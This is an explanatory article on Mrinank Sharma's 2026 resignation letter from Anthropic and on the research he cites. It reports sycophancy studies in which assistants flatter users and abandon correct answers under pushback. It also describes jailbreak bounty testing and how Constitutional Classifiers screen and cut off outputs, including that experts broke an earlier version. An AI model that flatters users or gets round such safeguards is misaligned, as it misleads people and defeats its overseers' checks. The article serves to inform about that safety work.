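# Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation letter from Anthropic

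## What happened on 9 February 2026, and who resigned?

Mrinank Sharma, a machine-learning researcher, led the safeguards research team at the AI company Anthropic. The team studied ways to reduce misuse of AI models and other harms from them. On Monday 9 February 2026, his last day in the job, he posted on X the letter telling colleagues he was leaving. Later that week he reprinted it in *Why I Left Anthropic*, a short note on Substack. In the letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He gave no example, so readers had to judge whether he was accusing Anthropic of something from a page of prose, four footnotes and the public record on him and the company.

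### Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of text and can write, answer questions, program and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. They included the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it seeks profit, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose.

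Anthropic presents itself as a developer that takes the dangers of its own technology seriously, and it describes advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence. It also points to occasions when it held back, starting with the original Claude. Anthropic finished training that model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, some months after ChatGPT came out. The company said it needed to do more internal safety testing and did not want to set off a hazardous race.

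By early 2026 Anthropic was also a very large business. Three days after Sharma's post, Anthropic (2026) reported run-rate revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a full year) of $14 billion and said it had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. The company was private until its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so in February outsiders knew about its finances mostly from its own announcements and from leaks to reporters.

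A safety researcher's resignation would attract some notice at any AI company, but Sharma's was more significant because Anthropic had built its reputation on its claim to take safety seriously.

### Sharma

Sharma came to AI safety from statistics. He took a master's degree in information and computer engineering at Cambridge, where he graduated top of his cohort, and then went to Oxford for a doctorate in machine learning. There he first built statistical models to estimate how much measures other than drugs and vaccines had slowed the spread of COVID-19. By his own account, that work made it into federal legislation and reached the scientists advising the British government. He then studied the theory of neural networks and, finally, sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. He continued to work on sycophancy in his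 next job.

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (*Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*) and The Deep Dive (*Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*). In the letter he wrote that he arrived in San Francisco "two years ago", which would strictly be early 2024. He may have been rounding, or he may have started work before he moved. In August 2024 he read a Mary Oliver poem aloud at a retreat for the company's alignment science researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

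Anthropic formed the safeguards research team in early 2025 and introduced it on its Alignment Science blog, naming Sharma as leader and listing nine other members. The announcement followed the release of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The team was to work on making models harder to jailbreak, automating red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weak points), and monitoring. The monitoring was meant to detect both people misusing a model and models that were themselves misbehaving.

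This was a research group of about ten people. In the same announcement, Anthropic distinguished it from the "broader Safeguards organization", which builds the infrastructure for releasing models, puts safety mechanisms into operation and maintains the rules for users. Sharma's team was to work closely with that organization and share its results with it. He led one safety research team among several groups with safety duties and did not run safety at Anthropic, but much of the press missed the distinction. The Deep Dive's headline called him Anthropic's "Safety Head", and Notebookcheck, in *The world is in peril*, called him its "head of AI safety", although CNN (2026) had already reported the company's statement that he was not the head of safety.

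Sharma's interests outside his job are useful background to the letter's tone. He writes poetry and already had a Substack, which he spoke of "softly" restarting in the note that reprinted the letter. In the footnotes, he credits Rob Burbea, a Buddhist teacher, as a source of much of his inspiration. On leaving, he said he planned to write, coach and do group work, and perhaps take a poetry degree.

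### The week of the letter

Anthropic was already in the news. On Friday 30 January it had released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work launched earlier that month, to fields such as law and finance. Investors feared the plug-ins could hurt established software firms, and on Tuesday 3 February Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, as Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it introduced as an upgrade to its "smartest model". Shares in financial-data companies then dropped, FactSet's by 10%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*.

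Anthropic was also raising money at the time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 4 February that the company was arranging for some staff to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, alongside a funding round that might bring in more than $20 billion. On 12 February Anthropic announced that the round had raised $30 billion, valuing the company at $380 billion including the new money.

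Sharma resigned between those two dates, and some reporters covered his exit alongside the market news. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore noted that it came after the sell-off and mentioned reports that Anthropic employees were worried about their technology's effect on jobs. Sharma mentioned neither the products nor the fundraising in his letter, so the timing tells us little about his reasons.

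Sharma's colleagues had the letter before the public did. It is undated, but he wrote in it, "My last day will be February 9th", so he probably wrote it before that Monday, though how long before is unclear. Notebookcheck's report that he stepped down "with immediate effect" therefore looks wrong.

"Today is my last day at Anthropic. I resigned," Sharma wrote on X, in a post that NE Herald reproduced in *'World in peril'* (2026). He attached the letter he had shared with colleagues. He recalled in the Substack note that he posted it before heading to work.

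Two of the footnotes seem odd in a letter to colleagues. In one, Sharma explains that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing two internal documents. In another, he identifies three people, including the researcher Sam Bowman, as his former colleagues, which most people at Anthropic probably already knew. Either he wrote the letter partly for outsiders or he added some of the notes for the public copy. He wrote afterwards that he had not expected a large audience and had only wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly" before a period of quiet.

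Sharma posted the letter on Monday 9 February. The post bears that date, and in it he called the day his last, which the letter gives as the 9th. Axios, in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), also put the announcement on Monday, as did Landymore and The Deep Dive. CNN's newsletter of Wednesday 11 February wrongly said he had posted the letter on Tuesday.

In a reply on X, Sharma added that he would be moving back to the UK and becoming "invisible" for a time. Hawley (2026) printed the body of the letter in *A 'World in Peril'* on Tuesday. By Wednesday and Thursday, CNN and Axios had covered it as part of a larger story about people leaving AI companies that week, some of them with warnings. People who came to the letter through CNN on Wednesday saw only a line or two of it, in an article about researchers "ringing the alarm bell on the way out", rather than the full farewell and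 closing poem available through Monday's link.

Sharma published the Substack note that same week, probably towards the end, since he wrote that he had left "earlier this week" and mentioned invitations from podcasts and news programmes. In the note, he reprinted the letter with its footnotes and said he was entering a period of silence.

### How many people saw it

Published view counts for the post differ by a factor of ten. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported roughly 1 million views and about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Notebookcheck reported more than 10 million views, and The Deep Dive, in an article apparently from the same week, reported more than 7 million.

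The view counts probably differ mostly because the writers checked at different times. Forty-eight hours from Monday morning runs to Wednesday morning, and Notebookcheck's article appeared on Friday 13 February. Views of a post only accumulate, so 1 million, then 7 million, then more than ten million could all be accurate. It would be strange for nine-tenths of the views to come after the second day, but coverage by CNN and Axios on the Wednesday and Thursday might explain it. The lowest figure may also date from before the 48-hour mark, since Lichtenberg was writing in September, seven months after the event, and may have used a number that someone had noted in the first hours.

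Notebookcheck isn't a perfect witness either. Its article has Sharma leaving to study philosophy, where he had written of a poetry degree. But a view count is something a reporter can read straight off the post, and The Deep Dive's figure makes a total in the millions more plausible. More than ten million by 13 February is the better estimate of the letter's reach in its first week, and 1 million is best treated as an early reading. (A view on X means that the post appeared on somebody's screen. How many people opened the attached letter, let alone its footnotes, is anyone's guess.)

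Lichtenberg compared the 1 million views of Sharma's letter with the 6.1 million views of a post by Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and openly criticised its priorities. But the 1 million covers two days, and Lichtenberg gave no time limit for Leike's total. By Notebookcheck's count, Sharma's letter, the vaguer of the two, had more views than Leike's post.

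## What does the letter say, and what does it allege about Anthropic?

The letter is about 560 words long, excluding the poem at the end, and Sharma spends fourteen of those words criticising Anthropic. In the rest, he gives thanks, lists work he was glad to have done, warns about the state of the world, explains why he felt he had to leave, and mentions some loose plans. Sharma's own copy on Substack is the best text to work from because it includes all four footnotes in full. Its body matches the version Hawley printed the day after Sharma posted the letter on X.

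### Thanks, and a list of work done

Sharma opens by announcing his resignation and the date of his last day, and then thanks his colleagues. He admires their "sincere desire and drive to show up" in a difficult situation and to contribute with integrity, their willingness to make hard decisions and "stand for what is good", their brilliance and their kindness. The praise is warm and more specific than politeness requires, and almost all of it is about people and their intentions. He writes nothing about the company's leaders, policies or products, so he neither endorses nor faults anything Anthropic decided.

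Sharma writes, "I've achieved what I wanted to here," and lists research on sycophancy, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that went into production, and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). He is "especially proud" of his recent work on internal transparency mechanisms and his last project, on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity".

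Sharma mentions the transparency mechanisms in only half a sentence, but they bear on the later criticism. He writes that they were meant to "help us live our values", which suggests he thought his colleagues needed some help doing so. But Anthropic evidently let him work on the problem while he was a team leader, and he was proud of the result.

Up to this point a colleague could have taken the letter for the goodbye of a satisfied employee. The next paragraph begins with "Nevertheless".

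### The peril passage and the book behind it

Sharma writes that he is continually "reckoning with our situation". He says the world is in peril from AI and bioweapons, and also from a series of interconnected crises already under way. In his view, humanity appears to be nearing a threshold where its wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world, "lest we face the consequences".

Sharma names only two crises, AI and bioweapons. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* also listed sycophancy as one, but the word appears in the letter only in the list of work he was glad to have done. He explains the situation in his first footnote, writing that some people call it the "poly-crisis", underpinned by a "meta-crisis".

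A polycrisis is a set of world crises that feed one another. For example, a war that cuts off grain exports can cause hunger and unrest in other countries, which then have less money and attention for a flood or an epidemic. People who use the word mean that dealing with each crisis separately will not work, because the others keep setting it off again. The metacrisis is the supposed deeper cause of the whole set. People disagree about what that cause is, and some who accept that crises interact see no need for a single cause.

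Sharma's "favourite resource" on the subject is *First Principles and First Values* by David J. Temple, a pseudonym that Marc Gafni and Zak Stein use for joint work. Gafni and Stein lead the Center for World Philosophy and Religion. Ken Wilber, who created a philosophy called Integral Theory, joined them for this book.

The book's diagnosis goes as follows. Temple, in *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, pictures civilization as a stack of three layers. At the bottom is infrastructure: buildings, machines and technologies. Above it is social structure, which means laws, contracts, business models and governments. On top is what Temple calls superstructure, the worldviews, stories and values that give the rest its point. All three affect one another, but Temple takes the top layer to be the root cause. On this view, climate breakdown, dangerous weapons and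 runaway technology have a common origin: modern culture has stopped believing that anything is really valuable, and has no shared account of what to aim for. Laws and engineering cannot fix that, so Temple wants a new story about value that all of humanity could share. (Temple often uses "meta-crisis" for the tangle of crises itself as well as for its root. Sharma keeps the two apart.)

Temple calls the proposed story CosmoErotic Humanism. It holds that value and consciousness are as basic to the universe as space and matter, and that intimacy exists at every level, so that even subatomic particles in some sense recognise and feel each other. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, published the day of the post, described the book and added that several people have accused Gafni of sexual assault, including two women who were underage at the time of the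 alleged misconduct. Sharma does not mention Gafni. His footnote recommends the book as a resource on the crises, which does not mean he accepts its metaphysics.

The footnote is more useful as a clue to where Sharma's warning that the world is in peril came from. His threshold sentence is very close to one of Temple's, who writes that wisdom about value "commensurate with our technological power" must emerge if humanity is to avoid driving itself extinct. The warning may therefore come from his reading rather than from something frightening he saw in the laboratory, as readers might naturally suspect of the head of a safeguards research team. Temple also warns that AI could trap people in "subhuman forms of life", and calls this danger the death of our humanity. Sharma's description of his last project, on how AI assistants "could make us less human", is similar, though he may have arrived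 at the phrase by himself.

The preface to Temple's book is dated October 2023, about two months after Sharma joined Anthropic. Sharma didn't need access to the company to agree with the preface, and nobody needed it to write the preface. His work may well have deepened his worry, but nothing in the passage about peril depends on inside knowledge, and he doesn't claim to have any.

Temple also describes the metacrisis as a "crisis of maturation" and denies that human evil or some great mistake caused it. This helps with the sentences that follow, because someone who thinks this way will tend to look for faults in a shared culture before looking for someone to blame.

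### The values passage

The two sentences that made the letter news come directly after the threshold sentence. In the first, Sharma writes that throughout his time at Anthropic he has "repeatedly seen" how difficult it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". In the second, he says he has seen this in himself, "within the organization, where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as well as in broader society.

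Reporters disagreed about who "we" are. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) took Sharma to mean the safety team, and Landymore took him to mean employees in general. Landymore's reading is better, because the "where" in the sentence refers back to "the organization", an odd name for a research group of about ten people. Sharma was also addressing colleagues, and a paragraph earlier he used "us" for the people his transparency work was meant to help. If he had sent the letter only to his own team, as Gizmodo reported, the narrower meaning would be somewhat more plausible, but in the post on X, which NDTV (2026) reproduced, he says only that he shared it with "my colleagues".

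That still leaves open whether "we" includes the executives. If it does, everyone at Anthropic is under pressure, presumably from competitors, customers and investors, and Sharma is complaining about the industry. If he meant staff below the top, the pressure could be coming from their own managers, and he is complaining about how the company is run. The sentence fits both readings because he never says who or what applies the pressure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* inferred that Anthropic might be departing from its principles to compete. That is a reasonable guess, but the letter doesn't mention competition.

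The verb "face" matters even more, because a person can face pressure every day and resist it every time. Sharma alleges that people at Anthropic are under pressure, without alleging that they give in to it. If he had written that they gave in, readers could have asked who did, when, and over what, and the company could have denied it. Evidence that Anthropic had often held firm wouldn't make his sentence false, and the company's executives could probably agree with it.

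The first of the two sentences supports the opposite reading, though. People don't usually say they have repeatedly seen how hard something is when it has always gone well. "Truly" also suggests values that govern more in name than in practice. And since Sharma says he has seen the same thing in himself, he is presumably not claiming that he always acted on his values. So it's fair to infer that he thinks people at Anthropic, including himself, sometimes gave in to pressure, but he could deny this without contradicting anything he wrote.

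He is much more definite about time. He writes "throughout my time here", "repeatedly" and "constantly", which together describe a condition that had lasted since 2023. This makes it unlikely that he was reacting to one recent event. NDTV noted online speculation that a rush to ship products had compromised safety, and Claude Opus 4.6 had launched only four days before his post, but a complaint about one launch would not explain what he says he saw "throughout" two and a half years. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*, read him as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles. His words about time also count against that reading, and he describes no earlier period when the company was better.

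He doesn't define "what matters most" either. Most readers will assume he means safety because of his job, and a title in his second footnote that includes the words "safety mission" makes that the best guess. Semafor tied the pressures to concerns about bioterrorism. Sharma says in the letter that he helped defend against bioterrorism, and he names bioweapons as one of the world's perils, but he doesn't connect either to the pressures.

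Sharma names himself first in the sentence, then Anthropic, then society, which gives him a share of the blame and presents the problem as a common human one. He doesn't claim that Anthropic is worse than other companies, or worse than he is. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) emphasized this and concluded that the letter is a lament about a problem both personal and structural, and contains no accusation.

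That softens the remark only partly, for two reasons. First, Sharma mentions himself and society in only a few words, but for the company he adds what the difficulty consists of and attaches a footnote. If he had meant only that everybody falls short, he could have stopped at "within the organization". Second, saying that a fault is common still means saying that Anthropic has it. Being likened to everyone else is especially awkward for Anthropic, because its reputation rests on being more careful than its rivals.

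### The two documents

The footnote to the remark about pressures is the most substantial of the four. In it, Sharma says he wrote about "this" in more detail in two internal documents, which he would like to share but may not. One is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the other is *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*.

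It would matter if Sharma had added this note later, because a reference to documents he may not show would look different if he wrote it after millions of people had already seen the letter. Gizmodo, Landymore and PC Gamer all mentioned the Temple book from the footnotes, but none of them quoted the note about the documents. Hawley's transcription omits the footnotes but has stray marks where reference numbers must have been: an apostrophe after the sentence about interconnected crises, another after the one in which Sharma says that what he must do becomes clear, and an asterisk near the line about ways of knowing. It has none at the remark about pressures.

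Even so, the note was almost certainly there from the start. PC Gamer counted four footnotes in the letter on X. Hawley's stray marks account for three of them, and the one left over is the note about the documents. There is also a dull explanation for the missing mark. Hawley's text of the letter has "Al", with a small L, wherever Sharma wrote "AI", and "away" for "a way". Software makes exactly these mistakes when it reads words off a picture, and a tiny raised 2 after a comma is easy for it to lose. Sharma, for his part, wrote on Substack that he had "copied" the letter there. (This settles what the public saw on 9 February. Whether the note was in the version his colleagues received is a separate question, and nobody has published that version.)

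The paper on transparency and accountability appears, from its title, to propose strengthening Anthropic's safety mission by letting people inside the company see more of what goes on and hold one another to account for it. That fits the mechanisms Sharma was proud of, and the paper may have contained the argument for them. *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds* is harder to place. It might be about how a company should act when it cannot tell how dangerous its models are. Pressure would matter in that situation, since people who want to go ahead can always interpret unclear evidence in the way that suits them. But this is a guess based only on the title.

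The word "this" is firmer evidence of what the documents cover. The reference number comes right after "what matters most" and before Sharma moves on to society, so he is saying that the documents deal with the pressures inside Anthropic. He had therefore put the complaint in writing, at length, while he still worked there, and the remark in the letter is a short version of something he had thought through. The documents may not describe misconduct, though. "Greater detail" could equally mean a list of incidents or an analysis of incentives with recommendations, which is what the titles sound like.

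### Why he was going, and where

After the values passage, Sharma explains his decision more introspectively. He writes that he comes to see what he must do by "holding this situation" and listening as well as he can. The third footnote, attached here, discusses Mary Oliver's poem *The Journey*, in which someone finally understands what they have to do and walks away from a crowd of voices demanding help and shouting bad advice. Sharma mentions that he had read the poem to three colleagues at the retreat in August 2024, eighteen months before he left, so it was an old favourite and not chosen to criticise Anthropic as he left, though a reader could take the voices to represent the company.

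He then says he wants to contribute in a way that "feels fully in my integrity" and that uses more of his "particularities", by which he seems to mean his own interests and gifts. Apart from the values passage, the remark about integrity is the closest he comes to criticism, since it implies that he did not feel he was working fully within his integrity at Anthropic. How serious a criticism this is depends on how much he meant by "fully", and on whether he felt compromised by things the company did or only confined by a job that left no room for poetry. His wish, in the same sentence, to use more of himself makes the milder explanation quite plausible.

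He also wants to explore the questions that feel essential to him, though he doesn't say what they are. He borrows descriptions of them from the poet David Whyte, who speaks of questions that "have no right to go away", and from Rainer Maria Rilke, who advised a young poet to live his questions before expecting answers. He concludes, "For me, this means leaving," speaking only for himself and not for his colleagues.

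He admits that his plans are vague. He quotes a Zen saying, "not knowing is most intimate", which comes from a story about a monk who sets out on a journey and admits he doesn't know its purpose. He intends to set aside "the structures that have held me" and see what emerges. He also wants to devote himself to "courageous speech", alongside the writing, the coaching and the possible poetry degree.

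The writing Sharma has in mind would treat poetic truth and scientific truth as "equally valid ways of knowing". He credits the phrase "ways of knowing" to Rob Burbea, his Buddhist teacher, in the fourth footnote. The idea is roughly that a poem can convey something real that no measurement captures, such as what it is like to lose a friend, and that this counts as knowledge in its own right. Sharma adds that both kinds of truth have something essential to offer "when developing new technology". This is the closest he comes in the letter to giving advice on how to build AI, and it would be hard to turn into a policy.

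He ends by thanking his colleagues again, wishing them well and copying out William Stafford's poem *The Way It Is*. The poem describes a thread that a person follows through life while everything around it changes. Other people have trouble seeing the thread, so the person has to keep explaining it, but cannot get lost while holding it. Here the poem reads as a request for trust from someone who knows that his reasons for leaving will look obscure to others.

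### How much of an accusation is it?

Sharma makes three explicit claims: that people at Anthropic are under constant pressure to set aside what matters most, that the world faces a set of connected crises of which AI is only one, and that he needs to leave in order to live and work as he thinks he should. He can speak to the first from experience, having worked at the company for two and a half years and led a team there, and only he can speak to the third. He writes about the crises as a well-read citizen and recommends a book, but his job gives him no special authority on most of them.

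He also implies that the pressure sometimes succeeded, that he had set out a fuller criticism in internal papers, and that his work at Anthropic somewhat troubled his conscience. These are reasonable inferences from his wording, but quoting him as having said them goes too far.

Sharma doesn't describe any decision he thought was wrong, or accuse anyone of breaking a rule or a law. He doesn't say that the company hid a danger or that its models are less safe than it claims. He doesn't mention Claude, any other model or the company's published safety rules, and he uses the word "Anthropic" only once, to announce that he is leaving. The only dates he gives are those of his last day and the retreat. The people he names are four poets, a Buddhist teacher, a fictional philosopher and three former colleagues who heard him read a poem. He doesn't call for any action, such as colleagues resigning,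 the company slowing down or governments stepping in.

The harshest reading the letter supports is that for two and a half years Sharma watched people at Anthropic, himself included, face continual pressure to put safety second, and saw them give in more than once. On this reading, his two papers on the problem and his work on a remedy weren't enough, he could no longer do the job with a clear conscience, and confidentiality prevents him from saying more.

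That reading is mostly consistent with the second paragraph, where Sharma thanks his colleagues for their integrity. He praises what they want and aspire to, and only people with values can feel pressure to set them aside. But the praise makes a harsher reading unlikely. If Sharma thought that Anthropic's talk of safety was marketing, or that his colleagues were hiding a serious hazard, he would hardly have thanked them for their readiness to "stand for what is good". Some of the warmth is conventional in a farewell letter, but if he had a low opinion of the company, he could have thanked people for their kindness without mentioning their integrity.

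Parts of the letter fit badly with its mildest reading, in which Sharma had finished what he came to do, wanted to write, and observed as he left that ideals are hard to live up to, at Anthropic as anywhere else. South First came close to this reading. It correctly noted that he gives readers no "single concrete allegation", and the letter's praise also fits easily. But in his post on X he introduced the letter as "explaining my decision", and the remark about pressures is in the explanatory part, after "Nevertheless" and before "For me, this means leaving". An idle observation about human weakness doesn't need the word "constantly", and it doesn't usually come with two confidential papers on the subject that the writer would like people to read.

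So the mild reading understates how seriously Sharma took the pressures, and the worst part of the harsh reading depends on lapses he never reports. He was most likely making a sincere complaint about the conditions people at Anthropic work under, one he had already put to the company in writing and that was among his reasons for leaving. He was not accusing anyone there of a specific wrong.

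## What work does the letter refer to, and does it explain the warning?

Most of the work Sharma lists in the letter is public, so anyone who suspects he saw something alarming in his job can start with the papers. The main exception is the internal transparency work, which he doesn't describe.

### Sycophancy and its causes

When Sharma began studying sycophancy, AI companies relied heavily on human ratings to train their assistants. People compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the one they preferred. A second model, called a preference model, learned from these choices to score answers by how much people would like them. The company then trained the assistant to give answers that scored highly. An assistant trained this way gets better at pleasing its raters, so if they like to hear that they are right, it can learn to tell them so even when they are wrong.

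Researchers had suspected this since at least 2021, and by 2022 they had shown that models would echo the political or philosophical views users stated when introducing themselves. Those tests were artificial, and it was still unclear whether the products people used did the same in ordinary tasks, and whether the ratings were to blame. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried to answer both questions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma led the project while affiliated with both Oxford and Anthropic.

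"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Each test varied what the user seemed to want to hear but not the facts. When a user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the assistants gave more positive feedback if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback if the user disliked it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly conceded a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce an assistant's accuracy by as much as 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants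 often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

To find out whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's rating data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user already believed. They then fitted a statistical model in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

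$$\sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about that feature, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The weight on agreement was positive, which means that raters favoured the answer that agreed with the user when everything else was equal. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of what raters chose. But the effects were modest, since no single feature moved the probability by more than about 6%, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

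The most quoted result comes from a harder test, in which the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and used the preference model behind Claude 2 to score persuasive answers that endorsed them against correct answers. The model scored the false answer above a correct answer with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correct answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers generated 4,096 drafts of each false answer and kept the most convincing. Crowd-workers given similar choices also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

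The 2023 paper supports the claim that human ratings probably cause some of the sycophancy in AI assistants. Training against Claude 2's preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while picking the highest-scoring of several drafts reduced others. The model was already sycophantic before this stage of training began, so the researchers inferred that earlier stages had contributed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) later expanded on that last observation by measuring sycophancy at each step of training in three families of open models. Much of it was in place by the end of pre-training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers. The preference training that followed often made little or no difference. In all three families, the four most sycophantic sets of training data consisted of example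 answers. If that holds generally, the people who choose the training data bear more of the responsibility for sycophancy than the people who rate the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the original explanation in another way. It re-examines three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma had used, and accounts for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate, and preferring agreement with a correct statement isn't a preference for flattery. The paper also summarises two other 2026 studies, in which Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were slightly more sycophantic across four datasets and that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal lives.

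The behaviour Sharma measured is well established, but his explanation now seems to account for less of it than it once did. Assistants from three competing companies behaved in much the same way, and the paper is about a weakness in how the whole industry, not just Anthropic, trained its models.

### Defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism

The defences in the letter are almost certainly Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop a model from guiding someone with little expertise through making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Companies train models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can get round the training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added separate models to check the main model's inputs and outputs.

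A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules for what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The researchers then use a language model to write many example questions and answers of both kinds, translate and rephrase them for variety, and train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger comes up, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases to accumulate.

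One classifier checks the user's message. The other checks the main model's answer as it appears, estimating after every few characters whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. This way, the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be written and checked before seeing any of it. Without rules on what is permitted, the classifiers would block a great deal of ordinary chemistry, so those rules matter nearly as much as the ones on what is forbidden.

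To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make progress. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720, and extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

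That early version also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical one. The figures for added refusals and computing that usually appear beside the 3,000 hours are for this second version. It increased refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal per 260 requests, and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. That is a strong result, but the 405 testers never attacked this version, so their failure is little evidence of how well it would have resisted them.

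The classifiers went into production in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of published rules that tie the strength of safeguards to what a model can do, at the time sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science education make or use such a weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was this capable but couldn't rule it out, so it turned the protections on as a precaution. The live classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, which is probably why Sharma wrote of bioterrorism, although much of the published testing concerned chemical weapons.

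By the time he left, his group had a replacement that needed less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) lists Sharma last among its authors, the place that usually goes to a senior researcher. The system evaluates an answer together with the question that prompted it, since an answer can look innocent on its own. It works in two stages to save computing. A very simple check reads signals that the main model already computes while it writes, and a classifier that needs more computing examines only the conversations flagged by this check. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing, which the user doesn't notice.

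In a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system would have refused about 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic put the extra computing at roughly 1%. The paper's headline saving of 40 times is relative to a compute-heavy intermediate design, and the drop in extra computing from 23.7% to about 1% is closer to 24 times. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. That result may partly reflect who did the testing, because Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

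### Which safety case did he mean?

Sharma doesn't give the title of the safety case, so it can't be identified with certainty from the letter. The best candidate is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), prepared for the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published it under the company's name, without a list of authors, but it has the form of a safety case, in which Anthropic sets out a standard, presents evidence and argues that its safeguards meet the standard. Much of the evidence comes from the classifier research. The order of events in the letter also fits this report, because Sharma mentions the safety case immediately after putting the defences into production.

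Another plausible candidate is Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, finalised in October 2025, about the chance that Claude Opus 4 might act harmfully against its developers' intentions. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, presented the report as the first of its kind from a leading AI company. Bowman was a colleague of Sharma's, and the remit of Sharma's team also included misbehaving models. Hundreds of people supplied information for the report, so Sharma may well have contributed. Still, "writing" a safety case suggests a larger role, and the misuse report is much closer to the work he is known to have led. Anthropic had also published earlier sketches of safety cases for more dangerous future models, but another researcher wrote them and warned that none fully succeeded.

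The misuse report records how Anthropic decided that a set of safeguards was good enough. The RSP required protections that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that the requirement could also be read more strictly, so that safeguards would have to cover unlikely paths as well or stop every attack, but rejected that reading as out of proportion to the benefit.

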